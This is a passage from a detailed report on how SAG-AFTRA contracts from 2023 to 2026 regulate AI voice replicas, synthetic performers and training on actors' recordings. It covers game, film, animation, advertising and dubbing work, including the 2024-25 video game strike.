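The union called the agreement experimental and limited it to one year. It is unclear whether the parties renewed it in January 2025, how many actors had made replicas under it, or whether any actor received the 300-line rate for a released game.

Replica stopped its service on 30 June 2025, as MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025) reported, leaving the union no company with which to renew the agreement. Replica cited a competitive market for startups and its failure to become profitable, offered refunds on recent purchases and looked for a buyer. It did not blame the union's rates, but it had been trying to sell licensed voices at union prices against much larger suppliers such as ElevenLabs and Microsoft, and any advantage from having the actors' permission was not enough to keep it in business.

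The closure also exposed a practical problem with the deletion rules. An actor's replica should have been deleted when the contract ended, but only someone with access to Replica's servers could check. This matters when a voice company fails, because its voices may be its most valuable assets and a buyer will want them.

### Narrativ and Ethovox

By then SAG-AFTRA had signed two more agreements with AI voice companies, and one of them dealt with a sale directly.

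Narrativ runs an online marketplace for audio advertisements. The company makes a replica of an actor's voice from a short recording, and advertisers offer the actor jobs for it. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024), which the union and Narrativ announced on 14 August 2024, applies the union's existing radio and audio advertising contract to these jobs. The actor must consent to each brand separately. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) on Narrativ, the advertiser must first name the product and supply the script, and the actor can then accept, refuse or ask for more than the union minimum.

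Several of its terms are stricter than Replica's:

- Narrativ may not use the recordings or the replica to train a foundational model.
- It must delete both when the actor leaves.
- It must take "commercially reasonable steps" to keep the voice secure, and promptly tell the actor and the union about any theft or unauthorised use.
- If an advertiser has not signed the union's contract, Narrativ itself signs as the employer for that job, so someone always owes the actor union terms.
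- During a strike under the contract, nobody may put the replicas to new use.

Without the strike clause, an advertiser could have kept making new commercials with the voices of striking actors. The addendum was due to expire with the main contract on 31 March 2025, after which the parties were to discuss renewing it.

Ethovox, whose chief executive Cissy Jones is a voice actor, wanted recordings to build a foundational model. No individual voice is supposed to be recognisable in the model's output, so there is no replica for actors to approve job by job, and SAG-AFTRA bargained over training itself. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024), announced on 28 October, actors receive $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half-hour. They also share at least 3.6 per cent of the model's gross revenue, in proportion to the hours of their audio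 in it. The union can inspect the company's books, and the company owes penalties for late payments.

An actor who records for ten hours, all used in a model made from 1,000 hours, earns $3,227 in session fees. If the model then earns $1 million, the actors' pool is $36,000 and this actor's share is $360. Revenue would have to reach about $9 million for the share to match the session fees. The minimum for old recordings is a single one-hour fee, however long they are, so Ethovox had good reason to look for actors with large archives. Those actors would also get a larger part of the pool.

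In return, actors gave up the right to withdraw. Their consent lasts as long as Ethovox uses the model, whereas an actor can leave Narrativ and have everything deleted. If Ethovox sells or transfers the model, the consent lapses until the new owner accepts the same obligations and the union, at its sole discretion, approves. If Ethovox had closed as Replica did, a buyer would not automatically have acquired the actors' consent with the software.

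Ethovox and the union also agreed that their contract would be "non-citable and non-precedential", so neither side can cite it as a precedent in another dispute. This conflicts somewhat with the idea of a roadmap, though it also stops other companies from citing 3.6 per cent as the standard rate. The agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless the parties extended it, and it is unclear whether they did. The revenue share should continue either way, since Ethovox owes it for as long as it uses the model.

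## The American video game strike and the 2025 contract

Actors who did not want a replica could ignore SAG-AFTRA's deals with AI voice companies more easily than the Interactive Media Agreement, the contract under which the union's members work for the large game companies. The companies that negotiate the agreement include production arms of Electronic Arts, Take-Two, Activision and Disney, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

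The agreement was due to expire on 7 November 2022, but the two sides extended it day by day while they negotiated. With no new contract, the union ended the extension on 25 September 2023. It called a strike starting 26 July 2024. These dates come from the preamble to SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, a contract the union offered to individual game producers during the strike.

Pay does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The interim agreement raised minimum rates by 7 per cent at once and by another 7.64 per cent in November 2024. Compounded, these raises come to 15.17 per cent, the same as the first increase in the contract that ended the strike. The two sides spent most of the next eleven months arguing about AI.

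### Games that stayed in production

A producer who signed the interim agreement could hire union performers for one named game during the strike. The agreement did not cover expansion packs or other content made after release. If the producer broke the terms, the union could cancel the agreement and picket without going to arbitration first. The eventual settlement with the large companies would replace the interim terms, so a small studio that signed early would not have a worse deal than its bigger rivals.

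The interim agreement included much of what the union wanted from the large companies on AI. A producer had to tell performers by the audition or the job offer if it planned to make a replica, including one that blended several people's voices. It needed their separate written consent, which any strike under the contract would suspend. It also had to warn the union before using generative AI for work that a person would otherwise have done.

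Some other games could also continue. Members could keep working during a strike on lower-budget games under a SAG-AFTRA contract that had rates for four sizes of budget. For games dubbed into other languages, SAG-AFTRA's *Independent Interactive Localization Agreement Wage Table* adds 50 per cent of the session fee to buy out later reuse. This resembles the payment in the union's Netflix dubbing terms, but the buyout does not apply to new material from a digital replica. A side letter to the old contract also exempted certain games from the strike, and members could decide whether to work on them.

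### The positions in March 2025

A SAG-AFTRA chart dated 11 March 2025 sets the union's AI proposals beside those of the companies. The chart is a useful record because it reproduces the contract wording each side proposed, but the union wrote its explanations of the companies' wording for members during the strike. The companies' position is easier to judge from their offer of 9 May, the *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

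The table compares the March proposals with the contract that members ratified in July. The last column relies mainly on two law firms' accounts, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* and Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

| Disputed point | Union, March 2025 | Companies, March 2025 | Ratified contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older recordings | Protected, whatever their date or source | Not protected | Protected if made under the game contract; weaker rules for other material |
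| When a replica counts | When the output is identifiable, or business records link it to a performer | When the output is "objectively identifiable" as the performer | "Objectively identifiable" |
| Blended voices | Company must disclose blending | No duty to disclose | A replica must be of one specific performer |
| Movement performers | Pay for replicas and reuse of all movement work | Replica pay for scripted cinematic scenes only | Replica rules for scripted cinematic scenes only |
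| Real-time generation | 5 times scale per game, every year | 5 times scale per game, once | At least 7.5 times scale |
| Strikes | Consent suspended | Consent suspended for struck games, except for replicas already generating speech in a game | Performers can suspend consent |
| Usage reports | Lines or shot counts, to performer and union | Reasonable efforts, on request | Report to performer within 90 days of release |

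### Who moved

The companies conceded most on older recordings. Their March proposal applied only to work recorded after the new contract took effect, so a studio could have used lines an actor recorded in 2019 to build a replica without asking the actor. The union told members that this made the whole AI section useless. By the start of May the companies had agreed to protect anything recorded under the game contract, whatever its date, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025). In return, the union accepted weaker rules for recordings made outside that contract.

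The union gave way on how to decide when a replica counts as a copy of someone. Game actors often voice monsters, soldiers and children who sound nothing like them, so the union wanted to use company records to identify whose recordings had gone into a replica and protect those people. The companies wanted an objective test of the output. They also pointed out that studios had long created expressive characters without actors.

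The union accepted "objectively identifiable" in its May counter-offer. The phrase covers a performer "in the role of a character", so a famous character's voice can qualify. But the contract does not define the phrase, and Davis+Gilbert expect disputes. The rules may not cover a replica that produces new monster noises from an actor's old ones, though the pay clause expressly counts a monster noise as a line.

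The companies also won on blended voices. When questioned, they confirmed that a replica had to match one performer, so a voice made from three actors might not count as a replica of any of them under the contract. The union's March proposal would have required the companies to tell an actor about blending, but its May proposal dropped this requirement. Actors on games with an interim agreement had the right to be told, and apparently lost it when the new contract took over.

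Movement performers record the walks and fights that animate characters. According to the union, the companies did not regard much of this work as "performance". The companies also argued that paying for each use was impractical because they lost track of movement recordings during development. The union therefore proposed an upfront payment of five times scale for each session that a company did not track. The companies instead offered an extra payment for reusing a performance in another game, which they raised from 100 per cent of scale in March to 125 per cent in May, or 135 per cent if paid late. Both sides made concessions on price, but the rules still did not cover replicas of ordinary in-game movement. The May text left open who the contract covers, with each side reserving its position.

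### Speech generated during play

Games could assemble speech during play long before generative AI. A football game, for example, might join recorded names and phrases into commentary, and both sides wanted that to continue without new rules. With real-time generation, the replica produces new phrases, so the actor cannot know beforehand what the character will say. In March the companies used the term "procedurally generated dialogue", which could describe either technique. By May they were using the union's narrower term.

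In March the union asked for five times scale for every year that a game used the technology, with consent lasting five years at a time. It argued that some online games run for a decade, so a single payment of five times scale would be worth about $500 a year. The companies offered that single payment and wanted it to cover unlimited ordinary dialogue from the replica, so that they might never need to hire the actor for that game again.

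The companies later separated the two uses. Their April offer set a minimum price of six times scale for three years of unlimited dialogue. The union objected that a company would choose this option only when it saved money. An actor whose part needed two sessions would still get two sessions' pay, while a lead who might have worked 40 sessions would get the equivalent of six. The companies withdrew the option in their final offer.

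On real-time generation, the union gave up annual payments and the five-year limit, and the companies raised the single payment to 7.5 times scale. The union also wanted the clause to lapse at the end of the contract, because nobody yet knew how much speech companies would generate this way, but the companies left the expiration out of their May offer.

In March the companies also proposed "Negotiated Use Rights", which would have let them use a replica in any way the performer agreed to, for at least ten times scale, or roughly $10,000. The union refused, comparing that minimum with the $82,500 that film producers had to pay before they could relax much more ordinary working rules. The companies' May offer did not include the proposal.

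### Replicas during a strike

The Narrativ agreement had barred new use of replicas during a strike. In their March proposals for games, both sides accepted that a strike should suspend consent to replica use in struck games. They disagreed about games exempt from the strike. A live actor could turn down work on an exempt game, but under the companies' wording they could have kept using that actor's replica.

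In April the companies offered to let performers suspend consent on exempt games as well, if they repaid part of their fee. The union estimated that this might cost an actor $6,000 or more per game. In their final offer, the companies dropped the repayment and instead asked for permission to finish generating any lines they had already paid for. It is unclear whether the ratified contract includes that permission. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* lists the right to suspend consent during a strike among the main terms of the deal.

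In its May counter-offer, the union accepted an exception for real-time replicas already in a game, acknowledging that switching them off might be too difficult and expensive. A character could therefore keep talking to players in a striking actor's voice throughout a strike.

### The settlement and the vote

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 9 June 2025, a month after the companies' supposedly final offer, and the union suspended the strike two days later. Members had until 9 July to vote, and 95.04 per cent of those voting approved the contract. It runs until 31 October 2028.

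The extra month appears to have brought the union some improvements. Davis+Gilbert describe two protections for replicas made from outside material that were missing from the May offer, including minimum pay for real-time speech. Members had an 11-page summary when they voted, and the full text came out only around the turn of the year.

### What the companies must do

A company needs written consent before it uses a replica. The performer must sign a separate document, or sign or initial the specific clause on replicas in the employment contract. The company must describe the intended use in reasonable detail, including whether the replica will generate speech in real time, whether the actor is returning to an old role, and whether the part involves profanity, sexual content or slurs. Game actors first won a right to information of this kind at the end of their previous strike, in 2017.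 Companies have some choice about what they disclose to live performers, but the union argued for stricter rules on replicas because the actor is not there to object to a line.

For most uses, a company cannot ask an actor at hiring to approve a replica for later games and must wait until there is a later game to discuss. Frankfurt Kurnit presents this as protection from pressure to sign away broad rights before the job starts. The companies' May offer makes an exception for a named franchise. The company can ask at the outset if it describes how it intends to use the replica across the series, though it must still agree on pay for each game. The union had already conceded this, while noting that nobody had defined a franchise. Many of the largest games belong to one, so the exception may matter a good deal.

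For dialogue that a company generates before release, the minimum pay is one session fee for every 300 lines or part of 300, the same unit used in the Replica Studios rates. Within 90 days of release, the company must tell the performer which characters used the replica and how it calculated the pay. In March the union had asked for more information, including an annual count of lines generated in real time, but the companies replied that they could not yet supply all of it.

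Several exceptions soften these rules:

- A company can use a replica for temporary dialogue in pre-production without consent if the performer has already worked on the franchise. It owes one session fee per game.
- "Processing practices" need neither consent nor extra pay. These include noise reduction, changes of pitch and timing, and "stitching", which was not on the interim agreement's list.
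- Under the May text, the rules do not apply when a replica alters a line that remains substantially as the performer recorded it.

The contract therefore distinguishes editing from replication, but it leaves plenty of room for dispute about where one ends and the other begins. A company can probably use a replica to repair one mispronounced word without getting the actor's consent or paying them, but it must do both to generate a different sentence. Because "stitching" is on the exempt list, a company could argue that a sentence built from old fragments also counts as editing.

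Enforcement goes through arbitration, and an arbitrator can award only money. An actor who proves that a company used a replica without consent could win damages, but the arbitrator could not order the company to remove the voice from the game. Both sides had agreed to this by March.

The rules also cover the output of AI systems far more than the inputs. In May the union told members that it did not want to police companies' inputs, only to protect performers affected by the output. The Italian dubbing contract, by contrast, banned training on actors' recordings. The union also did not try to stop companies from using synthetic voices that resemble nobody. It called this a very large accommodation and asked in return for a list of the AI-generated characters in each game. The companies' final offer contained no such list, only an acknowledgement that generative AI might affect employment.

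### Replicas made from outside material

The contract has separate, weaker rules for an independently created digital replica. A company makes this kind of replica from material outside the game contract, such as a film or a podcast interview, or by prompting a generative AI system with the performer's name. The rules cover only performers who have worked under one of the union's contracts in the previous three years and do not have a job on the game. They apply only if the output is objectively identifiable as that performer.

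The company still has to obtain specific written consent and agree a fee, but the contract sets no minimum for ordinary dialogue. Under the companies' May offer, even contributions to the union's health and retirement funds were open to negotiation. A studio that generates 900 lines from an actor's old game recordings must pay at least three session fees. If it works from a podcast instead, it can offer $200, and an actor who badly needs the money might accept. The companies stated in their offer that they did not intend to use these replicas to avoid the main rules, but the price difference still gives studios an obvious reason to look for podcasts.

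Two terms in the ratified text, as Davis+Gilbert describes them, limit this incentive. Even a minimal ("de minimis") amount of material made under the game contract moves a replica into the better-protected category, though the firm notes that the union has not explained what "de minimis" means. The minimum for real-time generation also applies however the company made the replica.

Some uses need no consent. One is expression protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, such as satire. Another is the use of a replica supplied by a third party that the performer has authorised, which could affect many more actors. If an actor licenses their voice to an AI marketplace, a large game company may be able to obtain it there without bargaining with the actor again. The actor's protection then depends on the terms of the earlier licence.

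An actor whose last union job was four years ago could fall outside the definition and so have no protection under the contract. The union also complained that the companies' wording covered prompts that used a performer's name but not prompts that used a character's name. A studio that typed in the name of its own character might generate the actor's voice and owe nothing under these clauses. The interim agreement had covered prompts with a character's name if the character was uniquely associated with one performer. In their May text, the companies promised only to obey the law when using replicas that the contract does not address.

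### The price of 900 lines in late 2026

The 15.17 per cent increase raises the session minimum from $956.75 to $1,102, the figure in SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table*. Further 3 per cent increases in November 2025 and November 2026 bring it to about $1,169.

The table compares three ways of giving a character a voice, assuming that the live actor records 300 lines a session. The session bonuses apply to both live and replica work. For real-time generation, a company owes the maximum bonus, which is $2,140 for ten sessions.

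| How the character speaks | Minimum fee | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live actor, 900 lines in three sessions | $3,507 | $375 | $3,882 |
| Replica, 900 lines generated before release | $3,507 | $375 | $3,882 |
| Replica, any number of lines in real time | $8,768 | $2,140 | $10,908 |

Employers also pay 17.5 per cent towards health and retirement benefits. For fixed dialogue, the choice between actor and replica depends on how fast the actor works, as it did under the Replica Studios rates, but the game company must now also pay for any session it needs to build the replica.

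The contract sets no price per line for real-time speech. The fee of 7.5 times scale would buy 2,250 lines of fixed replica dialogue at about $3.90 each. If 100,000 players each hear 20 new lines, the character speaks two million lines, and the actor earns about half a cent for each, including the bonuses. The actor gets the same amount if hardly anyone talks to the character, so the minimum pays less per line the more players use the feature.

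For a game that used the feature for a single year, the final terms pay more than the union's March demand, because they guarantee 7.5 times scale rather than five. From the second year on, the March demand would have paid more. Over five years at today's rate, it would have paid $29,225 before bonuses, more than three times the $8,768 that the contract guarantees.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, while the two sides were still arguing over these terms, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could talk with players in real time. His voice was an AI copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had originally voiced the character and had died the year before. Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* reported that Jones had signed an agreement allowing the voice company Respeecher to use his archived recordings in this way.

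On 19 May SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions, which had signed the union's game contract, with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints. The union objected that Llama had replaced the work of actors who previously imitated Vader in games, and had done so without telling the union or bargaining over terms. It did not dispute Jones's right to license his voice, and said it welcomed estates' control over replicas. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) likewise describes the dispute as more about process than technology.

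The case is awkward for a system built on consent, because Jones had agreed to the copying of his voice, and the actors with a grievance were others whom nobody had copied. The 2025 contract would probably not have helped them, because its new clauses do not require a company to seek consent or bargain when it obtains a replica from a third party that has the performer's authorisation, as Respeecher had Jones's. The union's charge relied instead on an employer's general duty under labour law to bargain before it changes working conditions.

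It is unclear how the charge ended. Epic kept using the technology, and by 20 April 2026 it had announced a feature called Conversations, which lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add characters that talk with players. These characters use language models such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, along with technology from the voice company ElevenLabs.

### The contract in its first year

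Under the companies' May wording, the AI terms would start on the first Sunday at least 90 days after the companies received notice of ratification. That would be mid-October 2025 at the earliest, with the first usage reports due in January 2026. The reports go to individual performers, and neither a report nor a grievance under the AI clauses appears to have become public. Companies may be complying, they may hardly be using replicas of union actors, or actors may not yet have noticed a breach. The reports were meant to make it possible to tell which explanation is right, but only the performers who receive them can do so.

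The union has meanwhile tried to get its members hired earlier in game development. Kerr (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA debuts new media agreement covering early prototypes and sizzle reels* that the union introduced the agreement in November 2026. Sizzle reels are short videos that developers use to promote a project. Developers have often used temporary voices or none at all at this stage. The 2025 contract also gives them the most freedom at this stage to use the replica of an actor from an earlier game in the series.

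## American film, animation and advertising contracts from 2023 to 2026

SAG-AFTRA settled AI terms with the Hollywood studios about a year and a half before it settled with the game companies. Its film and television members struck from July to November 2023, and the contract that ended the strike generally required studios to get an actor's consent before using a digital replica in the actor's place. The contract made an exception for translation, so a studio could use a replica to deliver an actor's lines in another language without consent. Later contracts for animation and advertising dealt with foreign-language versions differently. In 2026 the studios agreed to drop the exception for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027.

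### The translation exception

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) covers replicas of an actor's voice as well as of the face and body. Before using one to create new footage or sound, a producer must give the actor a reasonably specific description of the use and get consent that the actor signs or initials separately from the rest of the employment contract. If the producer uses the replica for scenes the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer estimates how many days the work would have taken and pays the actor's daily rate for them. The actor also earns residuals as if they had performed in person.

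A later paragraph of the contract lists changes that need no consent. Most are routine post-production, such as noise reduction and small corrections of pitch or timing, but the list also includes adjusting an actor's "lip and/or other facial or body movement" or "the voice of the performer to a foreign language". The contract also exempts changes needed for sale to a particular market, and gives as examples cutting talk of a plane crash from the version shown on flights and altering dialogue to suit a country's cultural norms.

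These examples show roughly what the studios wanted. They sell a film abroad in many versions, often after the cast has moved on to other jobs. Asking every actor with a speaking part for permission in every language would turn a routine step into long negotiations, and one refusal could leave a single character with another actor's voice. Replicas also allowed a French version in which the voice still sounds like the star's and the lips match the words, which ordinary dubbing could not do.

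Members asked why the union had left dubbing out of the consent rule. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* answers that the older film and television contracts already permitted dubbing and that the exception reflected current practice. That was accurate, but the older kind of dubbing put another person's voice over the actor's picture. The new exception let a studio copy the actor's own voice and give it words in a language the actor might not understand or be able to check. The actor probably had no claim to an extra fee either, because the contract's pay rule excludes scenes the actor performed in person, and a translated scene is one of those.

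The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* describes the exception as applying to independently created replicas, but the contract refers only to replicas made on the job and to alterations of a recorded performance. A studio still needed an actor's consent to use a clone of their voice in a film they had never worked on.

Translation was a minor complaint compared with some of the others. Members on the picket lines had raised the idea of banning AI altogether, and many had wanted to stop studios from training AI on their work. The union replied that federal labour law limits what it can bargain over, that it cannot control companies it has no contract with, and that it could not win a training ban in that round. The studios promised only to meet regularly to discuss what, if anything, they should pay for using actors' recordings to train systems that create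 synthetic performers. When members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a replica, the union said the short answer was yes.

### Cartoon voices

Television animation got its own AI terms a few months later, in a contract that members ratified in March 2024, according to Slator's *Screen Actors Guild’s New Game Localization Contract Limits AI Use for Dubbing*. In a SAG-AFTRA statement, the co-chairs of the negotiating committee called it the union's first animation voice-over contract with protections against the misuse of AI. The terms appear in SAG-AFTRA's February 2025 bulletin, *A.I. for TV Animation*. Several of them adapt the film contract to performers the audience never sees.

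The most useful change in the animation contract was to drop the requirement that a replica sound like the actor's natural voice. Under that requirement, a studio could have cloned a character voice, such as a squirrel's squeaky falsetto, and owed the actor nothing. The following year, the game companies held out for covering only replicas that listeners could objectively identify.

Under the contract, if a studio digitally alters a performance into a foreign language, the actor is eligible for residuals based on the distribution of that version. The bulletin does not list a right to refuse. The residuals may be worth more than that right to many actors, because a cartoon can sell abroad for years and few supporting actors would risk the job by objecting. However, residuals don't help an actor who does not want to be heard in a language they don't speak.

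Residuals for using a replica in other work also improved. They now take into account both what the studio paid to use the replica and the time the actor would have spent performing. The earlier method treated the actor as hired for one day.

The contract also acknowledges that the term "voice actors" covers only humans. This clause requires no payment, but it would make it hard for a producer to argue that software had filled a voice actor's job. Producers must notify the union and bargain over payment before using generative AI to create any synthetic voice, including one for a non-human character. The 2023 film contract imposed this duty only when a synthetic performer took a human role, which would have left out most of the cast of many cartoons. A producer also needs an actor's consent before typing the actor's name into a generative system. The film contract required consent only if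 the prompt also named one of the actor's facial features, which gives little protection to actors known only by their voices.

### Advertising

Advertisers accepted stricter terms than the studios had. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 Commercials Contract runs for three years from 1 April 2025, and its AI terms also apply to the union's separate audio advertising contract. The Joint Policy Committee negotiated both contracts for large advertisers and their agencies. SAG-AFTRA announced that members had approved them by 96.90 per cent to 3.10 per cent.

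SAG-AFTRA's published summary defines a digital replica as a computer program, made from a performer's voice, image or performance, that can generate new performances by itself. The definition applies even if no one would recognise the performer. The rules apply no matter who made the replica, so an advertiser can't pay less by building one from a podcast, whereas a game company can for ordinary dialogue.

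An actor earns at least one and a half session fees for each commercial performed by their replica. The advertiser then owes the same use fees as for a live performance, and the same holding fees, which keep a commercial available between periods of use. The use fee for an unseen performer in a streaming commercial is $7,500 for a year, so the session payment is often the smaller part of the actor's pay in a longer campaign. Because the session payment is higher for a replica, an advertiser does not save on the actor's pay by using one for a single commercial, though it may save on studio time. No session payment is due if the actor could have recorded the material in a session the advertiser had already paid for. This exception could eliminate the payment for most short scripts, because an actor can record many thirty-second spots in one session.

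Under the consent rules, an actor can approve a replica for future commercials, provided that they are for the same advertiser and product line and the description covers them. Consent lapses for the duration of any strike. The union and the advertisers had planned to provide a standard consent form, but Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* reported that it was not ready when the agreement began. Producers therefore had to use the contract's alternative, a separate signed document.

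An advertiser may keep the replica until the last commercial that uses it reaches the end of its permitted run, normally 24 months. It can negotiate extensions of up to 24 months each. When that permission ends, it has 90 days to delete every copy and certify the deletion in writing. The Replica Studios agreement also required deletion, but actors had no practical way to check it. A certificate does not prove that the files are gone either, but a company that certifies deletion and keeps the files has signed a false statement.

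Under the advertising contract, companies need the union's consent to train AI on actors' recordings. This rule is the closest American counterpart to the ban in Italy's dubbing contract, although the union, rather than the individual actor, decides. An advertiser may not use a synthetic performer mainly to save money, and if it does, it owes the union's benefit funds what a person would have earned. If a synthetic performer appears with at least one human on camera, the advertiser pays the funds one and a half session fees plus use and holding fees. If there is no human on camera, the two sides bargain over the amount. These payments support performers' pensions and health cover, but none of the money goes directly to the actor who missed out on the job.

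The contract is less clear on translation. Its revised editing rules confirm that changing a voice-over into a foreign language is a permitted edit, and its replica rules do not limit existing editing practices. An advertiser might therefore argue that it can have an actor's replica read the Spanish version without the actor's consent. The definition of a replica supports the opposite reading, that the advertiser needs consent and owes the fee, because a Spanish line the actor never recorded is a new performance.

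### The studios reverse the rule

The studios and SAG-AFTRA began negotiating a new film and television contract on 9 February 2026, paused on 15 March and reached a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). AMPTP, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, bargains for the studios and streaming services. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

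The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the new translation rule as a reversal. For films and programmes that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027, producers must obtain an actor's consent to use a replica to dub the performance into another language.

A film that starts shooting in June 2027 stays under the old rule, even if its foreign versions come out in 2028 and keep selling for decades. The delay presumably spares the studios from reopening contracts and distribution plans they had already settled.

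Studios may also find consent easier to obtain than it seems. The 2023 contract lets a producer put the consent clause for a film in the actor's employment contract for that film, as long as the actor signs or initials the clause separately. A studio could therefore ask for consent to foreign-language versions when it hires the actor. The union had already told members that a producer may turn down someone who refuses. Unless the 2026 contract changed the pay rule for scenes performed in person, the actor has no minimum fee to fall back on and must use the right to refuse as a bargaining tool. That right helps a star whose French voice is worth something to the distributor, but an actor in a minor role will probably just initial the clause.

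Even so, the reversal means actors will now know when a studio intends to copy their voice into other languages, because the request has to describe the use. They can also ask for conditions, such as approval of the translation. The reversal gives no say to the dubbing actors abroad whom the replica would replace.

The change seems to cover only translation into another language. The 2023 exemption for market-specific changes also covered English dialogue, and the summary does not mention a change to that. A studio can apparently still use a replica to replace the plane crash line in the version shown on a flight from New York to Los Angeles.

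### Other 2026 terms that affect voices

The 2023 contract defined an employment-based replica as one made on the job with the actor's "physical participation", and an independently created replica as one made for a film that did not employ the actor in that role. A studio that cloned an actor's voice from the soundtrack of the film they were working on could argue that the result was neither. This gap was a particular problem for voices because cloning software needs only a short recording. The 2026 contract clarifies that a replica made without the actor's participation, for instance from footage shot for the film, still counts as employment-based and carries the same protections.

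The 2023 contract required consent for independently created replicas but left the price to negotiation. The minimum is now an actor's day rate, and the actor earns residuals whenever a live performer would.

In its 2023 answers to members, the union had acknowledged two other weaknesses. If an actor had consented to a replica before a strike, a producer could keep using it during the strike to the extent agreed. The contract also had no rules on how to store replicas. The 2026 terms bar a producer from using a replica during a strike wherever the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. They also limit access to people with a legitimate business need and require commercially reasonable efforts to keep replicas secure. The strike clause is unlikely to be tested soon, since the contract runs until mid-2030. It would not stop a studio from using replicas to translate films shot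 before July 2027, because that use needs no consent.

A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for the actor's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the obligations in writing, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably withhold approval. These terms are weaker than Ethovox's earlier agreement, which gave the union sole discretion over a sale of the company's voice model. But they cover the case that worried members in 2023, in which a company closes and somebody buys its files.

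The studios conceded very little on AI training. If a studio grants a paid licence to an outside company to train a publicly available commercial AI system on union performances, it must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask for a meeting, under a confidentiality agreement, to discuss the licence and any pay for actors, but it cannot block the licence or claim a share. A studio that trains its own system, or licenses its films to a sister company, has no duty under this clause to tell the union. The notices at least give the union a way to learn which deals exist, which it would need to know before bargaining for a percentage in 2030.

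### "Significant additional value"

Synthetic performers drew much of the public attention because of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. SAG-AFTRA had been expected to propose what people called the "Tilly Tax", a payment into a fund whenever a production used a synthetic performer, equal to what a union member would have earned. According to two studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, this was a non-starter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

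The studios agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise perform unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must notify the union, bargain on a fixed schedule, and show that the synthetic performer adds something a digital replica of a real actor could not. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the fee a human actor would have earned.

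The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the uncertainty deters companies from using synthetics, since an arbitrator might decide that a synthetic fails the test. He expected arbitration to take about a month, long enough to disrupt a shooting schedule. Relying on this uncertainty is reasonable while synthetics are rare and producers are cautious, but it could also work against the union. The first arbitrator to rule on a synthetic will have wide discretion, and a reading of "value" that favors producers could set the standard for later cases.

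The comparison with replicas is the firmer part of the test. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person still has to explain why a consenting, paid actor's replica could not do it. Producers have few arguments for using a synthetic voice, since a replica of a suitable actor's voice can say anything a synthetic one can.

The definition of a synthetic performer also helps voice actors, because it covers only figures that no natural person voices. A producer who wants an AI-generated face on screen can therefore avoid the whole procedure by hiring somebody to speak for it, and the union's 2023 guidance confirms that the contract would then cover the voice work. No one knows how many such jobs there will be.

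### The votes

Members ratified the film and television contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42 per cent in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Martin Cid Magazine gave the turnout as 19.25 per cent, so fewer than 18 per cent of eligible members voted for the contract. The turnout could reflect broad contentment or a belief that the result was settled. Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported that ratification was widely expected and that a strike had never looked likely.

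Members worried most about jobs, and consent clauses do little to address that worry. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged a genuine fear that mass use of replicas and synthetics would severely reduce work for ordinary actors. An actor can refuse a replica of their own voice, but the 2026 terms do not stop a studio from hiring one willing actor, licensing the replica and using it for several small parts once given to different people, as long as it pays each time.

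The studios proposed the four-year term, and the union says it agreed only after they offered enough in return for the extra year. The longer contract means that any mistake in the AI terms will probably last until 2030.

The old television animation contracts had been due to end on 30 June 2026. In October the union asked members to vote on new ones with annual wage increases, better residuals and expanded AI protections, according to Lang (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. Members had ratified them by the end of the month. The new contracts last four years, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

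### SAG-AFTRA's own dubbing agreements

SAG-AFTRA's members also dub foreign films and series into English, under contracts whose AI terms were at first much stricter than Hollywood's. The *Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists Dubbing Agreement*, a model contract from before the strike, bans replicas of the dubbing actors. The actor's pay covers the recording only as it was made, and the producer may not alter the words spoken. The producer also needs the union's agreement to replace a dubbing actor with a replica of anyone, living or dead.

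In March 2023 SAG-AFTRA and a group of dubbing companies signed the *Negotiated Dubbing Employers Agreement*, which replaced this ban with a promise that any terms the union and AMPTP agreed on digital copies of voices would automatically become part of the dubbing contract. The union and AMPTP did not agree on any such terms until eight months later. The arrangement benefits dubbing actors because they receive what a much larger group of performers wins, including the 2026 improvements, without having to strike for it.

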